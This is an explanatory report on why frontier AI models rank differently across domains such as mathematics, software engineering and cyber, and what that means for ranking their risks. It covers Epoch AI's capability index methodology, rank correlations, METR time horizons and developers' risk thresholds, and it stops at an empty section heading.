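# How frontier AI models rank differently by domain, and what that means for ranking their risks

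## What it means for models to rank differently by domain

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Successive models from one developer make up a model family. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that one team can run on any number of models. The research organisation Epoch AI fits the results of many benchmarks to a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the top two models on the ECI are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

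Models can rank differently in a single domain than they do overall. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, September 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Epoch AI calculates these domain-specific ECIs by keeping its estimates of how hard each benchmark is and recalculating a model's ability from the benchmarks in one field (*Domain-specific ECI*).

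How models rank matters more in fields where a capable model could help someone do serious damage. A government deciding which model to test first, or a developer deciding how tightly to guard a release, needs to know which model leads in hacking or virology, and that may not be the model with the best overall score.

### Hazard domains and the bodies that test them

A hazard domain is an area in which a capability could enable severe harm. The main ones are cyberattack, biological weapons, and autonomous action or AI research by the model itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats cyberattack and biological weapons as misuse, where a person causes the harm with a model's help. In the paper's account, automated AI research has no single route to harm but could worsen other dangers, such as concentrated power or loss of control over AI systems.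 Mathematics and software engineering are not, strictly speaking, hazard domains, though a model needs considerable software engineering skill to do AI research.

Dangerous capability evaluations test models for hazardous abilities, and they take more forms than ordinary benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses automatically graded question sets, longer written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, and simulated computer networks for models to attack, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also studies people who use the models. It found that non-experts who used frontier models to write protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group who had only the internet.

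A result like that is about frontier models as a class. But ranking the models requires a test that is easy enough to repeat on each one, usually a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes benchmarks as the only type of evaluation whose results are easy to compare numerically across developers.

Five bodies test models from many developers, and most of the evidence on who leads where comes from them:

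- AISI, a government organisation founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its trends report shows the best score to date in each domain and avoids comparing named models or developers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Developers take part voluntarily, and Cybersecurity Dive reported plans to test Google, Microsoft and xAI models before release.
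- METR, a non-profit, measures time horizons: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. For lack of capacity it skips some releases, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges.
- Epoch AI maintains the ECI, for which it combines its own test runs with scores from independent leaderboards and from developers' reports.
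- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes a dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies, and SecureBio has run some of the same tests on a model before its release.

### Harnesses and saturation

A fair comparison of two models needs the same test conditions as well as the same test. One of those conditions is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and working memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with different harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness.

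Many outlets then reported the 99.9% without mentioning the harness and compared it with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, though TNW had published the mismatched comparison itself. Astra still ranks far above Sol when both use the standard harness, with 62.7% against 7.8%. But the change of harness alone moved Astra's score by 37 points, which is much more than the gap between two models with similar scores.

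A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as 98%, so a much better mathematician could score at most two points higher. Epoch AI notes that a wide span of abilities produces nearly the same score close to 0% as well as close to 100%. METR has run into the same problem in measuring time horizons. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that METR must build much longer ones. In a ranking, a saturated test makes unequal models look tied, whichever of them is better.

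### Why developers' own ratings give no common order

Developers also rate the risks of their own models, but these ratings can't be compared directly. Twelve developers have published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most policies contain capability thresholds, meaning levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions. Each developer writes its own thresholds, and the differences in wording matter.

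Anterola and colleagues compare three developers' approaches to cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold (September 2025) is based on outcomes. A model crosses it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds (April 2025) are based on what the model can do. Its "High" level includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, among other things. Its "Critical" level covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human involvement. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, though the company still runs cyber evaluations. The same model could therefore be "High" under OpenAI's rules, below Google DeepMind's threshold, and unrated under Anthropic's policy.

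OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Neither of the other two frameworks has an equivalent level, so the announcement can't be used to rank Astra against any Claude or Gemini model. Shared tests help somewhat with that comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on the cyber version of the ECI. They caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

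*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes many thresholds for not specifying who is using the model. A model that can automate an attack on a hardened target when an expert directs it may be of little use to a novice, so a threshold that doesn't specify the user could be read as met or not met. The paper also criticizes many frameworks for judging a new model against earlier AI systems, because the model's rating then depends partly on what was already on the market when it was released.

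The evidence behind the ratings varies too. In the model cards (the technical documents that accompany a release) that Epoch AI examined, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Even if the evidence were the same, a threshold would only separate the models above it from those below, without ranking the models on either side.

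### What counts as a rank reversal

A rank reversal occurs when model A beats model B in one domain and B beats A in another, each by more than measurement error. Write sᵢ(A) for A's score in domain i, and eᵢ for the error on the difference between two scores in that domain. A and B show a reversal across domains i and j if both of these hold:

sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B) > eᵢ

sⱼ(B) − sⱼ(A) > eⱼ

Each line compares two models on one test, so the two domains don't need a common unit. One domain's score could be the percentage of virology questions answered correctly, and the other's could be a time horizon in hours.

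Whether two models rank differently by domain depends largely on the error in their scores. Suppose A leads B by 70 to 60 in the first domain, where the error is 4, and trails by 55 to 58 in the second, where it is 5. The order of the raw scores flips, but the second difference is within error, so A leads in one domain and ties in the other. Some of the error comes from luck in individual attempts, which testers can reduce by repetition (AISI generally runs each task ten times per model). Some comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce that part. Epoch AI will calculate a domain-specific ECI from as few as two benchmarks, so a gap of two or three points between models deserves some caution.

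One model's lead over another can vary by domain without the order reversing. If A is 20 points ahead of B in mathematics and 5 points ahead in cyber, with an error of 3 in each, A has a relative strength in mathematics but ranks above B in both. Similarly, a model family can have a relative weakness in a domain and still lead it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models with their own overall scores. A model with an overall score of 165 and a mathematics score of 163 underperforms at mathematics in that sense, but it would still rank first in mathematics if every rival scored 160.

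Leads also change over time, and comparing scores from different months can produce a reversal that never existed on any one day. Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with 166. By 23 October it was tied for first with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, according to Mantell and Stewart. Fable 5.1's score had also risen, by two points. Epoch AI fits its scale jointly to all its data, so new models and results can shift the score of a model that has not changed. A fair test for a reversal uses both models' scores in both domains from the same version of the scale.

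### Why a high rank correlation can hide a change of leader

Researchers often summarise how well two orderings agree with a rank correlation, a number that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the exact opposite). The usual one is Spearman's. For each model, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With n models and no ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Take five models whose order is the same in two domains except that the top two change places:

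| Model | Rank in domain i | Rank in domain j | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. That is the highest value two different orderings of five models can reach, yet these two have different models in first place. Swapping D and E instead would also give 0.9 but leave A first in both orderings, so the coefficient measures the amount of difference without showing where in the list it occurs.

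Longer lists hide a swap at the top even more. Swapping the top two models gives a rank correlation of 0.988 with ten models and 0.9996 with thirty. A study that includes many old and weak models can therefore report near-perfect agreement between two domains even though the leaders differ, and decisions about dangerous capabilities often depend on the top of the list. Ranks also leave out the size of each gap. A and B might be one point apart or thirty, so a swap in the ranks counts as a reversal only if it passes the test against measurement error.

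### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks which frontier model is the most dangerous might mean any of the following:

- Which model is the most capable overall?
- Which model is the most capable in a given hazard domain?
- Which model poses the most risk as deployed?

The ECI attempts to measure overall capability. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. Measuring capability in a hazard domain requires tests from that domain, and the most capable model may differ for each hazard. If one model leads in virology and another in cyber, "the most capable model" could mean either one until someone says which hazard they are worried about.

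The risk from a deployed model depends on its capability, on who can use it, and on its safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules meant to keep users from drawing on its dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues represent these last two factors with a multiplier on expected harm. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can reach through a developer's interface. It falls below 1 when access is restricted, and it can rise above 1 when anyone may download the model's weights, since users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. On that reasoning, a weaker model with open weights could pose more risk than a stronger one that only vetted organisations may use. How much weaker it could be is uncertain because Anterola and colleagues chose the multiplier's values as illustrations, which they would like to replace with audited measurements of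 how well safeguards perform.

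## How many test scores become one index, and what the index leaves out

Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so any ranking of models by overall capability has to handle missing data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would hold. Averaging each model's available scores would favour models tested on easier benchmarks.

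Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, can get around this by estimating test-takers' ability and test difficulty together on one scale. A student with 60% on a hard exam can then rank above one with 80% on an easy exam, if enough other students have taken both exams to compare their difficulty. IRT usually uses whether each answer was right or wrong, but the ECI uses the overall score on each benchmark, a bit like treating a whole exam as one question with partial credit.

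### Which scores go in

Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI expects its own test runs and the independent leaderboards to reduce this bias, since both report results, good or bad. Test conditions still differ. Ho and colleagues used consistent set-ups for Epoch AI's internal runs, but the outside sources generally didn't test different models with the same harness.

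Every score has to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out leaderboards that use chess-style Elo ratings. To qualify for the index, a model needs at least four normalised scores between 0.1 and 0.9, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 1.

The mix of tests can affect a model's overall score even when every test score is accurate. If a model performs at 160 in mathematics and 152 in everything else, and all tests count equally, its overall score is 156 when half its tests are mathematical and 154 when a quarter are. The real calculation gives some benchmarks more weight than others, but two models with identical skills could still get different overall scores because they took different tests.

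### The curve that links capability to a score

The ECI method predicts each model's score on each benchmark with a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, and exp is the exponential function. C_m is the model's capability, published as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability, and a_b is the benchmark's slope. When C_m equals D_b, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model is predicted to score 50%.

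The slope determines how fast the predicted score rises around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Predicted score on WeirdML | Predicted score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
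| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates two models near 145 ECI, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

Running the equation backwards gives the capability that a single score p implies:

C_m = D_b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a_b

Suppose model A scores 60% on a benchmark with difficulty 145 and slope 0.1, and model B scores 30% on a different benchmark with difficulty 160 and the same slope. A's score implies a capability of about 149 and B's about 152. B ranks higher with half of A's raw score, although the two models never took the same test.

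That result depends heavily on the difficulty of B's benchmark, which is itself an estimate. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks somewhat, since few models had yet scored well on the newest ones. If the true difficulty in the example were 155, B's implied capability would fall to about 147 and A would lead. Such errors especially affect the top of the ranking, where the tests that separate the best models are often the newest and hardest.

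### The fit and the two anchors

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so they have to be estimated together. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares, choosing the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, give better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons. The model starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, and it uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. Each benchmark b also gets its own noise level σ_b. If μ is the predicted score, the standard deviation of the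 observed score around it is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

This equals σ_b at a predicted score of 50% and falls to 0.6σ_b at 90%, so scores near 0% or 100% vary less in the statistical model. An AI model's published ECI is the mean of its plausible values, and its 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

The distribution that describes this noise can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The logistic curve suggests why it might. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% implies 44 points. The full fit reduces this gap by also using a model's other scores, but the cut-off probably matters most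 for the best models because they have the most 100% scores.

The fit also leaves the scale without a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Nor does doubling all of them and halving every slope. Epoch AI settles both by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The two anchor models have fixed scores and therefore no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An ECI of 160 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 2 points is about seven weeks of progress, and a gap of 10 is between eight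 and nine months.

Small gaps are hard to distinguish from error. In the data behind that trend, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The leading models in October 2026 were about as close: Mantell and Stewart put Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. (Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*.) Overlapping intervals don't by themselves show that two models are tied, because the errors in their scores may be correlated. Each plausible solution from the Bayesian fit includes a score for both models, so a more direct check is to count the share of solutions in which one model scores above the other.

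### Refitting the index on one domain

To calculate a domain-specific ECI, Epoch AI recalculates a model's capability while holding the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes at their average values from the general fit. It uses the older least-squares method and the same two anchors. The model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks, so a test it has saturated doesn't count towards the minimum.

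A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does about as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 160 would be expected to. For a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, the curve predicts a score of 38% for a model with a general ECI of 155 and 50% for one at 160. The model with a Math-ECI of 160 scores around 50% on such benchmarks. Its performance outside mathematics must be somewhat below 155, because the general figure already includes its mathematics scores.

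A domain-specific ECI compares a model only with other language models, so a Math-ECI above a model's general ECI doesn't mean that the model is better at mathematics than at law by some human standard. It also can't show whether models are improving faster in one field than in another. If every model improved unusually fast in mathematics, the general fit would account for the extra speed by giving mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes, because it allows each model only a single capability score. With those slopes held fixed, the Math-ECI would then rise at about the same pace as the general ECI. This limitation matters little for ranking models within a domain, since one family can still move up or down relative to the others.

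Epoch AI calculates the intervals by bootstrap, repeating the estimate on resampled data to see how much it varies. For each of 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes from the general fit, it resamples the model's scores in the domain ten times, with replacement, and refits the capability each time. The interval again runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting 10,000 estimates.

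Resampling also shows how uncertain an index based on only two benchmarks is. Suppose one score implies a capability of 158 and the other 168. Half of the resamples contain both scores, a quarter contain only the first, and a quarter contain only the second. The interval therefore covers roughly the whole range from 158 to 168, which is wider than the gap between most frontier models.

The Cyber-ECI needs an extra step because the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. The general fit therefore gives Epoch AI no cyber difficulties or slopes to hold fixed. Epoch AI first runs a separate joint fit, using the older method, with 34 cyber benchmarks added to the general ones, and then follows the usual procedure. The joint fit supplies 200 sets of benchmark values instead of 1,000, so the cyber intervals come from 2,000 estimates.

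The general ECI shown beside a Cyber-ECI comes from a separate fit, the published Bayesian one, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects the difference in fits. The Cyber-ECI may also lag behind updates to the general index, and some models have a Cyber-ECI but no general ECI. If the general pool still holds about 41 benchmarks, cyber tests make up nearly half the benchmarks in the joint fit, which could pull its estimate of overall capability towards cyber. Comparing two models' Cyber-ECIs avoids mixing fits.

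The general ECI is a poor guide to hacking ability if a model's cyber skill differs much from its other skills. The pool has hardly any cyber benchmarks, so a model could become much better at cyberattack alone and its general ECI would barely change.

### How much one number explains

The method assumes that each model has a single capability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made this assumption for simplicity, then checked how well the method predicted the scores. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

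They also tried to predict METR's time horizons from capability. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85 for the logarithm of the time horizon. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. So one number can predict much of models' performance on other tests, at least across the wide range of models in the sample.

However, some of the errors followed a pattern. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialise.

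Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis (PCA) to look for such patterns. PCA builds weighted sums of the benchmark scores, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

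The first component captured about half of the variation in models' scores. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that scores high on this component tends to do well on everything, so the component is a general factor, the single dimension that accounts for more of the variation than any other.

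The second component was of borderline significance, only slightly larger than the components found in random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. These included The Agent Company (0.42), a simulated workplace, and OSWorld (0.35), which tests computer use. It gave negative weights to the video benchmark VideoMME (−0.35), the visual benchmark VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models highest on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness".

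The analysis filled many gaps in the data with estimates from each model's five nearest neighbours, which could make the data look more orderly than it is. The named models are also no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so the finding can't show how far today's leaders differ. Still, the Claudiness component is uncorrelated with the general one, so two models could have the same general score and be at opposite ends of the Claudiness scale.

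### Correlations between benchmarks and subjects

Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, using pairs with at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, it was 0.79. For pairs from different categories, it was 0.68. The page's description of its methods gives these last two figures the other way round. That is almost certainly a slip, since the main text describes agreement across categories as nearly as high as agreement within them. (The page also counts 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another.)

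Two tests with a rank correlation of about 0.73 can still order models differently. With only five models, the best model on one test could come third on the other, with the rest keeping their relative order, and the correlation would still be 0.7. In a larger sample whose scores follow a joint normal distribution, 0.73 implies that about 23% of all pairs of models change places between the two tests. The same calculation gives about 20% for benchmarks in the same category and 25% for benchmarks in different ones, so by this measure, moving to a different category adds only a little disagreement. Some of the changes in order come from noise in the tests.

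Other researchers also find a strong general factor, though its size depends on which models and tests they include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks in 19 models. That is far more than the half that Epoch AI found, but Krakauer used similar question-and-answer tests, while Epoch AI also included agentic and visual ones.

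Krakauer then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The drop suggests that specialisation has grown, but the later group had only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

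*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also finds a general factor across ten benchmarks, using data from 156 models. The researchers then gave ten models new tests adapted from human neuropsychology. Scores on these tests correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks, but the tests also measured separate abilities. In one task, a model had to search boxes for hidden tokens without repeating itself. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the images that contained no new information. A general factor summarises the tests used to calculate it, and may not predict how a model will do on a different kind of task.

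Model rankings also differ from one academic subject to another. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 4,272 models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. They estimated each model's ability separately in every subject and defined general ability as the ranking closest, on average, to all the subject rankings. Across pairs of subjects, the correlation between raw scores had a median of 0.916 but ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, so the models' rankings differed considerably between some subjects.

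The models in that sample were far from the frontier. About 98% were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models, and the median size was 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Size may explain much of the agreement. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a similar public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model scale. When Kearns modelled scale separately from capabilities, that factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the data better. If a general factor mostly separates large models from small ones, it does little to help rank models that are all very large.

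### Why high correlations don't settle the order at the top

Most of these correlations come from samples that mix strong models with much weaker ones. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Krakauer also argues that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests.

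A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let each model's score in a domain be its general ability plus a deviation that is specific to that domain. The deviations are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and standard deviation s. If general ability has a standard deviation of g in the group of models under comparison, the correlation between two domains is

g² / (g² + s²)

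Suppose the domain-specific deviations have a standard deviation, s, of 2 ECI points. In a sample of models released over several years, the standard deviation of general ability, g, might be 15, which gives a correlation of 225/229, or 0.98. The four leading models of October 2026 have scores of 169, 169, 166 and 166, so g is 1.5 and the formula gives 2.25/6.25, or 0.36. The domain-specific deviations are equally large in both groups, but they barely lower the correlation in the first because general ability varies so much more there.

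### The chance that two domains disagree

The same model gives the probability that two domains put a particular pair of models in different orders. Suppose A's general ability exceeds B's by d. In any one domain, A's lead is d plus the difference between two independent deviations. Each deviation has variance s², so the difference has variance 2s² and standard deviation s√2. The probability that A leads in that domain is

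p = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two domains disagree if A leads in the first and B in the second, which has probability p(1 − p), or if B leads in the first and A in the second, which has the same probability. The total is

P(disagreement) = 2p(1 − p)

With s = 2 and d = 2, d/(s√2) is 0.707, p is 0.760, and the chance of disagreement is about 36%. With the same s and d = 10, p is 0.9998 and the chance of disagreement is about 0.04%.

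| Gap in general ability, d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 36% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 7% | 31% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.04% | 7% |

The value s = 2 is illustrative, not estimated from data. It doesn't look too large next to the scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, where Astra was 4 points above its general ECI in mathematics and 2 below it in software engineering. But those scores made news because they diverged, so they may overstate the usual deviation. Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within 1 point of their general ECI in mathematics.

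How often two models change order between domains depends mostly on the ratio of d to s. At the frontier's recent pace, models released about nine months apart would differ by around 10 points, and their order should rarely change between domains unless s is quite large. Rival models released within a couple of months of each other may differ by 2 points or less, so a different order in another domain would not be surprising. The order is less likely to be the same in every domain as more domains are added. With d = 2 and s = 2, the chance that A and B rank in the same order in all of three domains is p³ + (1 − p)³, or about 45%.

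These figures count any change of order, however small. A rank reversal also requires each lead to exceed measurement error. If e is the lead required in both domains, the probability becomes

2 × Φ((d − e) / (s√2)) × Φ((−d − e) / (s√2))

With d, s and e all equal to 2, this is about 8%, compared with 36% for any change of order. The calculation treats the underlying scores as known and uses e only as a minimum gap, but it still suggests that many changes of order among models with similar scores will be too small to count as reversals.

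The assumption of independent deviations is probably wrong in practice, since many domains draw on the same skills. Let c be the correlation between a model's deviations in two domains. For two models with equal general ability, the chance of disagreement is then

1/2 − arcsin(c) / π

This is 33% when c is 0.5 and 67% when c is −0.5. Two domains that both depend on long agentic tasks would presumably have a positive c, so a model that leads in one is more likely to lead in the other. Agentic tasks and very hard mathematics have opposite signs in the Claudiness component, which suggests that c is negative for that pair and that their rankings differ more often.

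## Mathematics against software engineering and long tasks

The best-documented reversal in frontier model rankings is between mathematics and software engineering, especially long software tasks. OpenAI's models have usually led in mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena testing platform run by ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, lists ten models that have held first place there. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google, one from xAI and none from Anthropic.

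Epoch AI found that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models have scored higher in software engineering than their own overall level. This relative strength didn't always put Claude ahead. In mid-2025 OpenAI also led on METR's time horizons, with 121 minutes for o3 and 101 for Claude Opus 4. The ranking of the two families clearly differed by domain only once Claude took the lead on long tasks.

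### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no successful time, a researcher usually estimates one. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as

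p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at just under 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. The predicted success rate is then 56% on an 8-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour one. Because the curve is so flat in this range, small differences in success on the longest tasks produce large differences in the horizon. For example, a success rate of 55% instead of 50% on 12-hour tasks would lengthen the 50% horizon to nearly 17 hours.

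METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a 50% success rate at a given task length doesn't have an even chance on every task, and two models with the same time horizon could fail on quite different tasks.

### Early 2026: long tasks and the Olympiad

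Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 overtook GPT-5 on time horizons. On METR's new task suite, its horizon was 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) against GPT-5's 214 (117 to 480), or 1.5 times as long. The size of the lead depended on the tasks. On METR's older suite of 170 tasks, the same models had horizons of 289 and 138 minutes, which made Opus 4.5's 2.1 times as long.

METR first estimated the time horizon of the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, at 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it corrected the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. The old fit penalized steep slopes, which flattened the curves and lengthened the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Even after the correction, Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured by 20 March, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro.

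Opus 4.6 did much worse on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems that require written proofs. MathArena gave GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Opus 4.6 47.0%. METR didn't add GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its results until April, so the March rankings from METR and MathArena both include Opus 4.6 but compare it with different rivals. They are evidence that the model families ranked in a different order on the two kinds of task, but weaker evidence about any one pair of models.

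Opus 4.6's time horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. If METR had used only the tasks it keeps private, the horizon would have been 7 hours 11 minutes, which is 40% shorter. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's gain over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the 40% drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

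*Beyond Benchmarks* warns that contests as small as the Olympiad can track the field's progress but can't reliably compare models. Each Olympiad problem is worth almost 17 percentage points. Still, the 48-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 equals nearly three problems, which is hard to attribute to an unlucky selection of problems.

The grading doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Three AI models graded the proofs before people reviewed them, and all three ranked the contestants in the same order. Opus 4.6's highest score from any of the three was 66.1%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it gave its own proofs 58.9%. However, MathArena ran GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and Opus 4.6 at "High", and a higher setting might have helped Opus 4.6 somewhat.

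### Why proofs and final answers give different gaps

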